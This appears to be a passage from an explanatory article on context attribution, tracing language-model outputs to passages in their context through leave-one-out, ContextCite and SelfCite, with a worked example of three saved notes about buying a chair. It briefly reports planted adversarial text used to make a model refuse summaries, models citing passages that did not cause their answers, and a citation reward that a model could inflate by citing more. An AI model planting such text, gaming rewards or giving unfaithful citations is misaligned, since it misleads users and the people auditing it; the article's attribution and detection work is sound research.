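# Context attribution: tracing a language model's output to specific passages in its context

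## What it means for a passage to have caused an output

Context attribution is the task of finding which parts of a language model's input led it to produce a particular output. A model's output depends heavily on its context, which is the text it continues. In a modern assistant, the context usually includes standing instructions from the company that runs the product as well as the user's question. It may also include documents from a search, results from other programs, and notes the assistant saved weeks earlier. When the assistant states a wrong date or refuses a harmless request, somebody will want to know which passage was responsible. A security team will want to know the same thing if it suspects an attacker of hiding an instruction in a web page. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) formally defined the task, and much later work starts from that definition.

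### How a model assigns probability to text

A model reads and writes tokens, which are words or fragments of words. For any sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next, and these probabilities change with the context. To write a reply, the software draws one token according to the probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

The same computation can score a reply that already exists. An analyst runs the model on the context followed by the reply and records, at each position, the probability of the token that actually comes next. The product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole reply given the context. A reply of three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9 has a probability of 0.36. This requires no new sampling. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026), for instance, keeps the tokens of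 the original response in place and only recomputes their log-probabilities. If an analyst instead removed a document and sampled a new reply, that reply might differ because sampling is random, or differ only in its wording, and it would be hard to tell how much the document had mattered to the original.

Multiplying hundreds of numbers below one gives a tiny result, so researchers work with logarithms, which turn the product into a sum. The log-probability of the reply above is log 0.36, or −1.02 (all logarithms here are natural). A reply that is certain has a log-probability of 0, and each decrease of 0.69 halves the probability.

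The logit is a second scale, defined as log(p/(1 − p)). A probability of 0.5 has logit 0, a probability of 0.881 has logit 2, and one of 0.119 has logit −2. For unlikely text, the logit and the log-probability change almost equally, and going from 0.001 to 0.01 adds about 2.3 to either. Near certainty, going from 0.99 to 0.999 still adds about 2.3 to the logit but only 0.009 to the log-probability, which cannot rise above zero. Cohen-Wang and colleagues chose the logit because it has no bounds, which makes it easier to predict with a linear formula.

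The choice of scale can change the attribution. *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) used one gradient-based method to score the prompt tokens of 120 questions, varying only the quantity to explain. The rankings for the log-probability and the plain probability of the answer's tokens had a correlation of 0.47, where 1 would mean the same order, even though the two quantities always rise and fall together. (The paper also tested the raw token scores that a model converts to probabilities. These are also called logits, but they are different from the logit meant here.) Removing one passage at a time gives the same ranking on both scales, because the passage whose removal leaves the lowest probability also leaves the lowest log-probability. The sizes of the scores still differ, so a passage that mattered twice as much as another on one scale may not have done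 so on the other.

### The task stated formally

The analyst divides the context into d sources, s1, s2, …, sd, and picks a target output, which may be a whole response, one statement in it, or an action. A context attribution method then gives each source a score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues define the score only as expressing how important the source was to the output, but they also give a test of importance, which is that removing a high-scoring source should change the output's probability more than removing a low-scoring one.

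Let f(S) be the probability of the target output when the context contains only the sources in the set S. A question about what caused the output is then a question about f, which has 2^d values for d sources, one for each subset. One example context from Cohen-Wang and colleagues has 98 sentences, and so about 3 × 10^29 subsets. We can't compute f for all of them, and even if we could, we would still need a rule for reducing the values to 98 scores, one per sentence.

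When the target is a single statement, the analyst computes the probability of its tokens given the context, the user's query and the preceding part of the response. This matches how the model generated the statement, but it can miss a document's indirect influence. In an example from Cohen-Wang and colleagues, the response is "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old," and a document in the context gives the birth year. If the analyst removes that document but keeps the first sentence when scoring the second, the age remains easy to predict because the response already states the year. The document may then get no credit for the age, even though it supplied the year from which the age was derived. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) addresses this gap by tracing influence through the model's own earlier sentences back to the prompt.

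Nguyen describes a related mistake, the self-attribution fallacy. Some methods score the model's own earlier tokens along with the prompt, and in Nguyen's experiment those tokens received 29% of the total, compared with 25% for the user's question. Someone tracing a false claim in a summary might see high scores on the summary's preceding words and conclude that the source document was not responsible. But such scores show what helped predict the next token, not what in the document misled the model. Nguyen recommends specifying five things before interpreting any score: the quantity to explain, what stays fixed, the target output, the process that generated it, and which pieces of text may receive credit.

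Attribution also requires choosing the size of the unit to score. Cohen-Wang and colleagues mostly score sentences. When they scored single words on a reading test, the scores predicted the effects of removal less well. They suggest that a statement may rest on many words at once, and that words depend on each other more than sentences do. Sentences can still depend on each other, as in their example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the middle sentence deletes a fact about Charlie and also turns the third into a claim about John. Whole documents have less of this problem, but a high score on a ten-page document doesn't identify the relevant passage. For an assistant with long-term memory, the natural unit is the memory entry, a stored record that the software can place in the context of a later session. Scoring entries is practical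 because an operator can delete them, but an entry may hold several facts or repeat a fact stored in another.

### Causing an output and supporting it

Suppose a document contains the sentence "The trial enrolled 400 patients, of whom 40 withdrew", and a model summarises it as "Forty patients took part". The sentence caused the error, since the number forty probably would not have appeared without it, but it contradicts the summary. Contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused an output, would return the misread sentence, while corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support an output, would return nothing. Cohen-Wang and colleagues use a similar case to explain why they chose contributive attribution, since a reader who sees the misread sentence can correct the mistake.

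In one experiment, researchers planted adversarial text in Wikipedia articles to make a small model refuse to summarise them, then checked whether an attribution method would find the planted text. For an article about Tupper Lake, New York, the method gave its highest score to a genuine sentence about a Vietnam War protester who set himself on fire. The model refused to summarise the article even without the planted text. A search for passages that support the output would have found nothing, because no sentence in an encyclopedia article supports "I cannot assist with that".

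The two terms come from *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (Worledge, Shen and colleagues, 2023). In that paper, support is a relation between two texts, so the same sources would support a sentence no matter which model wrote it, whereas contribution is specific to one model. The paper also distinguishes a change in an output's probability from a change in its meaning. For example, removing a source might turn "3,475 kilometers" into "3,475,000 meters", which changes the wording but not the claim. Scores based on the log-probability of a fixed text can miss this difference.

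Citations that a model writes itself are also generated output, so they may not identify the passages that caused its statements. In the format used in *SelfCite* (Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues, 2025), each sentence of the context is numbered, and the model writes a statement, then the numbers of the sentences it cites, then the next statement. Nothing in this procedure forces the cited sentences to match whatever produced the statement. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) describes the risk that a model answers from what it learned in training and then adds a plausible, or even correct, citation to a passage that played no part in causing the answer.

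*Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that answers that the capital of Germany is Berlin and cites a document containing that sentence. The model may have taken the answer from the document, or it may have already had the answer and cited a document that agreed. The output is the same in both cases, so reading it can't show which happened. The paper calls a citation faithful only if the cited document was among those retrieved, supports the statement and had a causal effect on it, and reports that up to 57% of citations in its experiments were unfaithful. *ProvenAI* (2026) likewise checks separately whether an answer is right, whether its citations match the expected documents, and whether removing a document changes the answer or the citations.

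Tracing an output to training data is also called attribution, and Worledge and colleagues first defined contribution for that setting. They compare the model with one trained without the source in question, which in principle requires training a second model. Context attribution keeps the same model and changes its input, so each comparison requires one more run. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) treats the two as separate problems, although its algorithm adapts a technique from training-data work.

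### When the answer comes from training

If a model would give the same answer whatever the context held, then f is constant, because the target output has the same probability under every subset of sources. No source caused the answer, so a contributive method should give each of them a score near zero, even a source that states the answer.

Trinh, Zhu and Szyller (2026), in *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows*, regard this as a serious weakness. Their example is a page of software documentation that correctly states that a command works in an older version of a library. If the model already learned this in training, as it may have, the page scores low, and a system that keeps only high-scoring evidence discards it. They distinguish between the *text* of a passage contributing to the output and the *knowledge* in it contributing. To test the second, they fine-tuned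 three models on a set of cybersecurity documents, then built contexts that mixed passages from that set with passages the models had not trained on. They adapted four attribution methods to label each passage as trained on or not. The best result was 52%, compared with 50% for guessing.

A score near zero correctly indicates that the text made little or no difference to the output, but it doesn't prove that the passage was irrelevant. Distinguishing an irrelevant passage from a redundant one takes other evidence, some of which may lie inside the model. In *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models*, Brink, Boer and Ulmer (2026) trained a simple classifier on internal activations to recognise whether an answer came from the context or from training, and it scored up to 0.96 out of 1 on their main accuracy measure. However, each of their training examples makes only one of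 these sources available, whereas Trinh and colleagues are concerned with passages that repeat what the model already knows.

### Three notes about a chair

Passages can also repeat each other. The following example uses an invented case and invented numbers, and is small enough to work through completely.

An assistant must decide whether to recommend a $1,000 office chair. Its context may contain any of three saved notes. Note A records that a costly purchase paid off for the user in the past. Note B repeats A in other words. Note C records that money is short this month. The logit of recommending the chair is −2 with no notes. It rises by 4 if A or B is present, with no further increase if both are, and falls by 1 if C is present. These rules determine the value of f for all eight subsets of the notes.

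| Notes in the context | Logit | Probability of recommending | Log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | 0.119 | −2.127 |
| A | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| B | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| C | −3 | 0.047 | −3.049 |
| A and B | 2 | 0.881 | −0.127 |
| A and C | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| B and C | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 0.731 | −0.313 |

All three notes are present and the assistant recommends the chair. Which note caused it?

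The table is consistent with three answers to what caused the output, depending on which comparison "caused" calls for. If we remove just one of the passages A and B, the probability is still 0.731, so neither caused the output. If we instead add just one of them to an empty context, the probability rises from 0.119 to 0.881, so each was enough by itself. Removing both leaves a probability of 0.047, which suggests that the pair caused the output.

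Most people would probably say that the good experience with the earlier purchase caused the recommendation, which attributes the output to a fact rather than to a note. Merging A and B into one source resolves the puzzle, but an operator can then no longer tell from the answer which entry to delete. One could also credit A alone because B is only a copy. That may be correct about where the information came from, but f treats A and B exactly alike, so no method that uses only these probabilities can prefer the original.

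Note C presents a different problem because it influenced the decision, but people would not ordinarily call it a cause of the recommendation. It lowered the probability of a recommendation from 0.881 to 0.731, and the assistant recommended the chair in spite of it. The assistant also recommends the chair about one time in eight with no notes at all, so a single recommendation might have occurred anyway. Any method that returns one number for each note builds in an answer to each of these questions, even if its designers didn't choose one deliberately.

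## Removing or isolating one passage at a time

The most direct way to score the three notes is to delete them one at a time and measure how much less likely the recommendation becomes. Let N be the full set of sources and f, as before, the probability of the target output. The leave-one-out score of a source s is

LOO(s) = log f(N) − log f(N without s)

The analyst runs the model once on the full context and once for each deletion, scoring the same target text every time. The score is positive if deleting the source made the target text less likely, and negative if it made the text more likely. The same subtraction works in logits. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026), which applies the score to the behaviour of AI agents, divides it by the number of tokens in the target so that long targets don't get large scores just because of their length.

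Leave-one-out measures necessity, meaning whether the output depended on a source when all the others were present. Deleting A or B alone leaves the logit of recommending the chair at 1, so each scores 0. Deleting C raises it to 2, so C scores −1. The method identifies the note that counted against the chair but misses both notes that led the model to recommend it. A fourth note giving the user's shoe size would also have scored 0, so the scores don't distinguish A from an irrelevant note.

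These zeros correctly predict what happens if an operator deletes only A. Cohen-Wang and colleagues point out that leave-one-out is by definition the best possible method for finding the one source whose removal most reduces the output's log-probability. But a zero doesn't mean that the note had no influence. Trinh and colleagues treat it roughly that way when they adapt leave-one-out to decide whether a passage or the model's training supplied an answer. They set negative scores to zero, convert the rest to shares of the total, and credit a passage only if its share is at least 1/k, where k is the number of passages. If no score is positive, the rule attributes everything to training. It would do so for the chair, although the notes together raised the probability of a recommendation from 0.119 to 0.731.

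*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) strongly recommends removing duplicates from the context before computing leave-one-out scores. This is easy when a search has returned the same page twice, but harder when one passage paraphrases another, because someone must first decide which passages have the same meaning. Shapley values avoid that decision by averaging a passage's effect over contexts with and without its duplicates, but they require much more computation.

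### Keeping one source and deleting the rest

The opposite test keeps one source, deletes all the others, and checks whether the output is still likely. This measures sufficiency. Chuang and colleagues define both tests for a set of sources E, which may contain one source or several:

probability drop = log f(N) − log f(N without E)

probability hold = log f(E) − log f(N)

For a single source, the drop is the leave-one-out score. The table gives both quantities in log-probabilities, with the shoe-size note added for comparison.

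| Source | Drop | Hold | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| B | 0 | 0.186 | 0.186 |
| C | −0.186 | −2.736 | −2.922 |
| Shoe size | 0 | −1.814 | −1.814 |

The hold separates A from the irrelevant note because B is no longer there to take A's place.

However, A's score is positive only because isolating A also removes C, which had been lowering the probability. If C had never been in the context, A's hold would be exactly 0, and so would its sum. Zero is a good result on this test because it means that the source alone does as well as the whole context. Sources that do nothing score well below zero whenever the context as a whole made the output more likely. It is more informative to compare A's score with the irrelevant note's, which is 2.0 lower whether or not C is present.

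Isolation fails when two passages work only in combination. Suppose one memo states that the Heron team has moved to the Leeds office, another states that the Leeds office closes on Fridays, and a user asks whether to visit the team on Friday. The model gives the right answer with probability 0.8 if it has both memos and 0.1 otherwise. Each memo alone then has a hold of −2.08, the same as an irrelevant memo. Deletion identifies both memos as relevant, because removing either one produces a drop of 2.08.

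So deletion misses duplicates and isolation misses complementary passages. Adding the two scores gives each Heron memo 0 (2.08 − 2.08), and notes A and B, in a context without C, also get 0 each (0 + 0). In both cases the sum ranks the passages above irrelevant text, but it doesn't show whether they repeat each other or depend on each other. An operator deciding what to delete needs to know which, because deleting one of the Heron memos changes the answer and deleting one of the duplicate notes doesn't. It is better to keep the two scores separate.

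### A training reward for citations

Chuang and colleagues had a different purpose, which was to train a model to cite better without human labels, and for that they needed a single number. When they add the drop and the hold, the full-context term cancels:

reward = log f(E) − log f(N without E)

Here E is the set of sentences that the model cites for one statement. Scoring a set handles duplicates better than scoring sources one by one. For the assistant's chair recommendation, the reward is 2.92 for citing A and B together, 0.19 for citing A alone, and 1.81 for citing all three notes. But the reward only ranks the citation lists that the model proposes, so one of those lists has to include both duplicates.

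SelfCite, the resulting system, started from an 8-billion-parameter model that other researchers had already trained to cite. For each statement, the researchers sampled ten candidate citation lists and kept the one with the highest reward. On a benchmark of long documents, this raised the citation score from 73.8 to 77.5 out of 100. They then trained the model to prefer the improved citations to its original ones, using examples built from 2,000 document-question pairs. The trained model scored 77.9 without sampling and 79.1 with it. Anthropic's commercial citation service, built on a much larger model, scored 81.3. On the benchmark's multi-document questions, the starting model scored 64.1. Choosing candidates by the drop alone raised this to 66.6, by the hold alone to 67.0, and by both to 68.8.

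Citing more text tends to raise the reward's first term and lower its second, so a model can increase its reward by citing more. In training without a correction for this, the average citation grew from about 84 tokens to 153, and the score on the multi-document questions fell to 60.5, below where it started. Adding random nearby sentences to the rejected citations until they were as long as the preferred ones fixed the problem and brought the score to 71.5.

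However, the benchmark's judge, GPT-4o, checks whether the cited sentences support the statement. The gains therefore show that a contributive reward produces better corroborative citations, not that the cited sentences caused the statements.

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether claims in a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They took a value, usually a year, that appeared in both the answer and the passages, replaced it with a false one throughout the passages, and asked the question again. They counted the original claim as coming from the passages if the model now gave the false value, and from memory if it repeated the true one. They then measured how well various scores separated the two groups, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Averaged over six models, leave-one-out reached 0.61, the drop for the cited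 passages 0.59, and the hold 0.67.

That is weak, and the researchers attribute it to more than duplicate passages. Deleting a passage removes support for every possible answer at once, and the model can often recover the same value from another passage or from memory. The score then stays small whichever source the model used.

### Making leave-one-out cheaper

Leave-one-out needs one run of the model per source, plus one for the full context. With each sentence as a source, the 98-sentence context that Cohen-Wang and colleagues use as an example would take 99 runs, each on all or nearly all of the text. Liu and colleagues combine several shortcuts to reduce this computation.

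The first avoids repeated computation. Most language models process text from left to right, and the intermediate results for each token depend only on the tokens before it. When the analyst deletes the 60th sentence, the software can therefore reuse the results for the first 59. Averaged over all the sentences, this halves the work in theory, and in practice it made the computation about 1.6 times faster. The scores don't change, apart from rounding errors.

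The second shortcut tests groups before their members. For a document of ten paragraphs, the analyst might delete each paragraph in turn, keep the two with the highest scores, and then test only the sentences in those two. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and in the researchers' data the correlation between them was 0.97. That relationship fails for duplicates. If notes A and B are in the same paragraph, deleting it lowers the logit by 4, but the notes' individual scores add up to 0. The analyst would find the right paragraph in the first round but couldn't determine each note's contribution in the second. If the notes are in different paragraphs, the analyst may discard both in the first round.

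The third uses a smaller proxy model to score the large model's response. The proxy can be a model that couldn't have written the response itself, as long as the probability it gives the response rises and falls in the same circumstances as the large model's. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the large model's own scores had a correlation of 0.94 with those of an 8-billion-parameter relative and 0.88 with those of a 1-billion-parameter one. Alternatively, the proxy can shortlist passages for the large model to score again. A shortlist of the 8-billion-parameter model's ten highest-scoring passages included 85% of the passages that stood out in the large model's own scores.

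Together these methods ran more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out. Attribution then took about a thirtieth of the time needed to write the response, because a model can score a finished text in one pass but must generate text token by token. At that speed, agreement with human labels of the important sentences fell by only 10%. The tests all involved answering questions from documents. Their contexts averaged between about 1,200 and 4,100 tokens and usually contained only a few relevant passages. It is less clear how well the shortcuts would work on an agent's history that is a hundred times longer.

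*Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* argues that such shortcuts have no guarantee of accuracy, and proposes a method that does. Instead of deleting tokens, the method gives each one a suppression level from 0 (fully present) to 1 (fully suppressed) and treats the output's score as a smooth function of these levels. Differentiating this function gives the first-order effects of all the levels at once. The algorithm estimates the remaining effects, such as interactions between tokens, by changing all the levels together in random directions. It then individually evaluates the few tokens whose estimates appear least reliable.

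To estimate every leave-one-out value to within about ε, the algorithm needs a number of model evaluations proportional to √log(1/ε)/ε. That number doesn't depend on the context's length, and the paper proves that no algorithm with the same kind of access to the model can do fundamentally better. But each evaluation takes more computation than an ordinary run, and the guarantee requires the higher-order effects to shrink quickly, a condition the paper calls stability. In the paper's experiments, a 1-billion-parameter model's behaviour on a small retrieval task was consistent with stability. Even a perfect estimate would give notes A and B a value of zero, because that is their true leave-one-out value.

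### What to put in the gap

Cohen-Wang and colleagues delete a source's text, and note that they could have replaced it with a placeholder instead. The choice affects the scores because any edit changes more than the information in the passage. Deletion shortens the context and moves later text closer to the beginning. Neutral filler of the same length keeps the positions fixed but adds new words. *When More Becomes Less* (2026), a study of how repeating a word affects language models, therefore tested both edits, deleting a block of thirty repeated words in one condition and replacing it with thirty random nouns in the other.

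A visible marker such as "[removed]" shows the model that something is missing. *AbsenceBench* (2025) tests whether models can identify lines cut from a text, and reports higher scores when a marker shows where the cuts are. An assistant that sees "[removed]" among a user's notes might become more cautious about recommending an expensive chair, and the analyst would wrongly attribute that caution to the loss of the note. The dials in the sketching method avoid both problems by reducing the model's attention to a token while leaving its text in place, but they require access to the model's internals.

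Abbas and colleagues replace a fact with a false one in every passage that states it. Duplicates therefore can't hide the fact's influence, but the result shows only that the context supplied the value, not which passage did.

The replacement also has side effects. At first the researchers edited the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the true year in a heading. Correcting this roughly halved the share of claims that they attributed to memory. For one 7-billion-parameter model, they attributed 4.6% of claims to memory when they moved dates by 2 to 5 years and 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years, presumably because the model was less likely to use implausible dates. The largest model tested, with 14 billion parameters, stated the true value and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases.

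None of these edits is neutral, so a control is useful. *Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* (2026) compares deleting the relevant passage with a sham deletion, which removes an unrelated passage, and finds no clear difference between the sham and the intact context. If the sham had changed the answers as much as deleting the relevant passage did, the effect would have reflected the editing rather than the loss of that passage.

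### When the provider gives no log-probabilities

Every score so far requires the probability that the model assigns to a fixed text, which many commercial services don't provide. *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025), which addresses the separate problem of identifying which model wrote a text, listed Google's Gemini and Anthropic's Claude among the models without log-probabilities at the time. Abbas and colleagues limited their study to open models because closed frontier models don't expose the values their method needs. *Context Attribution with Multi-Armed Bandit Optimization* (2025), however, ran its experiments through commercial services that returned log-probabilities for each token.

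Without them, an analyst can generate many responses from each version of the context and count how often the target output appears. The exact wording of a long response will almost never recur, so the analyst has to count a broader outcome, such as the assistant recommending the chair.

This approach introduces sampling error. The true rate of recommendation is 73% with all three notes and 88% without C. If the analyst collects 20 responses for each version, the margin of error on the difference (at the 95% level) is about 24 percentage points, more than the difference itself. With 100 responses each, it is about 11 points, but doing that for a 98-sentence context would take 9,900 responses. Sampling error is a bigger problem for rare outputs. With only note C in the context, 20 responses would include no recommendation about 38% of the time, and the logarithm of zero is undefined, so it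 is safer to compare the rates themselves rather than their logarithms.

*Does the Selected Object Reach the Reader?* used three responses per version for each of 64 questions and compared the average rates of exact answers. Averaging over many questions can show that deleting relevant passages affects answers in general, but three responses are too few to show which passage caused a particular answer. The researchers also chose the 64 questions because the passage had affected their answers before, so the size of the effect wouldn't apply to ordinary questions.

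Another option is to convert each new response into a number by comparing it with the original. Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models*, call this conversion a scalarizer and test several. The multi-armed bandit paper uses a standard measure of similarity in meaning as one of its checks, because deleting an important passage should make the response less similar. This method can use every response, even those that share no wording with the original. But responses also differ when the context is unchanged, and a similarity score may barely change when "not" is added or removed. Before attributing a change to a deletion, the analyst needs to know how much responses vary when nothing has been deleted.

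The last option is to score the original response with an open model. This removes the sampling error, because the open model's log-probabilities are exact, but they come from a different model than the target. The correlations of 0.88 to 0.94 that Liu and colleagues report are for proxies in the same family as the target. Accuracy fell somewhat when they used a proxy from another developer, which may be the only option for a closed model. A proxy may also have learned a fact in training that the target had to read in the context, in which case it will underestimate the passage's influence. Unlike sampling error, the error from using a proxy doesn't shrink with more computation, and the analyst can't measure it directly without the target's log-probabilities. A reasonable compromise is to use the proxy to pick a handful of passages that seem influential, then delete those and resample from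 the target.

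## Removing many passages at random and fitting a linear model

Leave-one-out misses notes A and B because deleting either one leaves the other in place. If the analyst instead deletes about half the context at random many times, some of the runs will lack both notes. ContextCite, the method that Cohen-Wang and colleagues introduced along with their definition of the task, works this way. It uses the random deletions to build a surrogate model, a simple formula that predicts how likely the original response would be with any subset of the sources. The weights in the formula are the attribution scores.

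### The procedure

1. Flip a fair coin for each source to decide whether to keep it. Every subset of the sources is then equally likely.
2. Run the language model on the remaining context followed by the original response, and compute the response's probability.
3. Convert that probability to a logit.
4. Repeat the first three steps, typically between 32 and 256 times.
5. Fit a linear formula to the results:

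predicted logit = b + w1·v1 + w2·v2 + … + wd·vd

Here v1 is 1 if the first source was kept and 0 if it was deleted, w1 is that source's score, and b is a constant. Each run gives the probability of every token in the response, so the analyst can use the same runs for every sentence and repeat only the fitting.

A linear formula assumes that a source has the same effect whatever else is in the context. This is more plausible for logits than for probabilities. If one sentence makes the odds of a response ten times higher and another independently makes them a hundred times higher, the two together make them a thousand times higher. Multiplying the odds by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to their logarithm, the logit, but not to the probability. The assumption also makes the scores easy to read, because each weight is the predicted fall in the logit when its source is removed.

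ContextCite adapts LIME, a 2016 method for explaining classifiers' decisions. LIME also fits a linear formula to random deletions, but it gives more weight to runs closer to the original input. ContextCite weights all runs equally, so its scores measure a source's average effect across contexts that are mostly missing about half their sources. That average can differ greatly from the source's effect in the full context.

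### The three notes, scored again

Three notes have only eight subsets, so we can use all of them and fit the formula by ordinary least squares, which minimises the sum of the squared errors. Because the eight subsets are balanced, each note's weight is the average logit with the note minus the average logit without it. A's weight is 1.5 − (−0.5) = 2. B's weight is also 2, C's is −1, and the constant is −1.

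| Notes in the context | Actual logit | Predicted logit |
|---|---|---|
| none | −2 | −1 |
| A | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 |
| C | −3 | −2 |
| A and B | 2 | 3 |
| A and C | 1 | 0 |
| B and C | 1 | 0 |
| A, B and C | 1 | 2 |

This improves on leave-one-out in that both notes that favoured the chair now get credit. But every prediction is wrong by exactly one logit. A's weight of 2 is the average of its effect when B is absent, which is 4, and its effect when B is present, which is 0, so adding A never raises the logit by 2. An operator who relied on this weight would expect deleting only A to lower the logit by 2, but the logit wouldn't change because B would still be present. Deleting both notes does lower it by 4, as the formula predicts.

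The weights would also be 2 and 2 if A and B were unrelated notes that each added 2 to the logit, or if the notes did nothing separately but added 4 together, as with the two memos about the Heron team. Deleting one note from the full context would lower the logit by 0, 2 or 4 in these three cases, respectively, but the operator can't tell from the weights alone which case applies.

Random deletion helps with two or three duplicates, but not with a fact repeated throughout a long document. If m notes repeat the same fact, a given copy matters only in runs that lack all the others, and its weight is 4/2^(m−1). With five copies each gets 0.25, and with ten each gets 0.008. The chance that any of 32 random runs lacks all ten is only about 3%. Cohen-Wang and colleagues themselves suggest that the linear formula may fail when many sources contain the same information.

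### Why 32 runs can be enough

In the paper's 98-sentence example, a model uses an article to answer a question about the weather in Antarctica in January. A formula with one weight per sentence and a constant has 99 unknowns, so ordinary least squares needs at least 99 runs to determine them. ContextCite used 32, so infinitely many sets of weights fit the data perfectly.

It can do this because it fits the formula with LASSO, a form of regression that penalises large weights. LASSO chooses the weights that minimise

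½ × average squared error + λ × (|w1| + |w2| + … + |wd|)

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty, and Cohen-Wang and colleagues use 0.01. The penalty is proportional to the size of each weight, so a source keeps a nonzero weight only if this improves the fit by enough to offset the penalty. The other weights become exactly zero. On the eight subsets of notes, λ = 0.01 would move every weight 0.04 closer to zero. A strong penalty removes weak causes along with irrelevant text. With λ = 0.25, the weights would move by 1, leaving A and B at 1 and C at 0, although C did influence the decision.

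If only k of the d sources matter, the number of runs required grows in proportion to k × log d, by a standard result in statistics. Every run tests all the sources at once, and the coin flips ensure that no two sources tend to appear together. For a fixed k, going from 100 sentences to 10,000 only doubles the number of runs required. The result assumes that the true relationship is close to linear, and it gives only a rate of growth, so it doesn't guarantee that 32 runs are enough for any particular response.

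To check that k is usually small, Cohen-Wang and colleagues deleted sentences one at a time and called a sentence relevant if deleting it changed the statement's probability by a factor of at least two. In a news-summarisation dataset, 95% of statements had at most 11 relevant sentences. In Natural Questions, a set of Google searches to be answered from Wikipedia, 95% had at most 6. Because these counts come from single deletions, they miss sentences whose information is repeated elsewhere in the context.

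The Antarctica example suits the method well. A sentence about temperatures on the Antarctic Peninsula scored 58.1, one about monthly averages at McMurdo Station scored 33.9, and the next highest score was 3.06. The effect of deleting the top two sentences together was about the sum of the effects of deleting each alone. Scores this large are possible because the target is a long passage of exact wording, which becomes extremely unlikely without its source. In another example, a model correctly answered that the Australian politician Robert Askin represented the Liberal Party. The top-scoring sentence, which stated this fact, scored only 0.039, perhaps because the model had already learned it in training or because the article repeats it. A fixed threshold for high scores would therefore treat the two responses very differently.

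### Two ways to measure accuracy

Cohen-Wang and colleagues propose two metrics. The first, the top-k log-probability drop, is how far the response's log-probability falls when the analyst deletes the k highest-scoring sources together. A larger drop is better because it means the method found sources the response depended on. For the chair, the top-1 drop is 0, because A and B tie for first place and deleting either one alone changes nothing. The top-2 drop is 2.74. The top-3 drop is only 1.81, because the third source deleted is C, which had been lowering the recommendation's probability.

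The second metric, the linear datamodeling score, tests predictions for random subsets. The analyst draws new subsets, adds up the scores of the sources in each, and compares these totals with the actual probabilities using Spearman's rank correlation. The correlation is 1 if the totals and the probabilities rank the subsets in the same order. Researchers first used this metric to evaluate attribution to training data.

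Over the eight subsets of notes, the weights of 2, 2 and −1 have a datamodeling score of about 0.81, which seems high given that the formula's prediction is wrong for every subset. One reason is that the score is a rank correlation, which ignores size, so multiplying every weight by ten would not change it. The score also averages over all pairs of subsets, including many that are easy to rank. The formula correctly ranks any subset containing A or B above the two that contain neither. Its mistakes are in the comparisons that would reveal the duplication. It predicts that adding B to A makes the recommendation more likely, but adding B makes no difference. It also ranks the full context above A alone, although the recommendation is less likely with the full context. Even the leave-one-out scores of 0, 0 and −1, which are zero for the notes behind the recommendation, have a datamodeling score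 of 0.57.

The metric has a further problem with long contexts, because it almost never tests a context like the original with one sentence missing. A random subset of 98 sentences contains about 49 of them. In a typical news summary from the paper's appendix, the logit of the target sentence ranged from about −175 to −25 over the random subsets. Even at −25, the model would write that exact sentence about once in 70 billion attempts. A high correlation in such a case mostly means that the formula can rank contexts that would not have produced the sentence.

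Cohen-Wang and colleagues recommend setting aside a few random deletions to check the surrogate before trusting it, for instance by computing the datamodeling score. Checking the prediction errors would also be sensible, as would deleting the top few sources from the full context, separately and together. In the chair example, these deletions take three extra runs and reveal the duplicates.

### Tests on articles and questions

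The main evaluation used up to 1,000 examples from each of three datasets. In TyDi QA, a model answers a question from a whole Wikipedia article. HotpotQA questions require combining facts from several short documents, and CNN DailyMail asks for summaries of news stories. The responses came from Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini, a model with 3.8 billion parameters. The researchers attributed each sentence of a response separately and compared ContextCite with four baselines:

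- leave-one-out;
- the average attention between the response and each source, where attention is the internal weighting by which a model draws on earlier tokens;
- the size of the gradient, which measures how sensitive the response's probability is to small changes in a source's internal representation;
- the similarity in meaning between a source and the response.

With 32 deletions, ContextCite matched or beat all four other methods on both metrics, and more deletions could improve its results. Attention came close for Llama-3-8B but did poorly for Phi-3-mini. In a smaller test on Llama-3-70B, ContextCite again beat attention and similarity.

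ContextCite saves more computation over leave-one-out on longer documents. TyDi QA articles have 166 sentences on average, so 32 runs are about a fifth of what leave-one-out needs. CNN DailyMail articles average 32 sentences, so the two methods need about the same number of runs. With 256 runs, ContextCite needs more computation than leave-one-out on average in all three datasets. It also cannot reuse much computation between runs, because a random subset usually differs from the full text within the first sentence or two. On short documents, the reason to use ContextCite is that it tests sources in many combinations.

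The averages also don't show the variation between responses. The appendix plots predicted against actual logits for 48 randomly chosen responses, using surrogates fitted to 256 deletions.

| Dataset | Median rank correlation | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNN DailyMail | 0.95 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| TyDi QA | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| Natural Questions | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.96 |

The lowest value, 0.37, may not be a serious failure. That response's logit varied by only about 3, so the context had little influence for the formula to explain. The second-lowest, 0.47, is more concerning, because that response's logit varied by more than 30.

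### Checking answers, pruning the context and finding planted text

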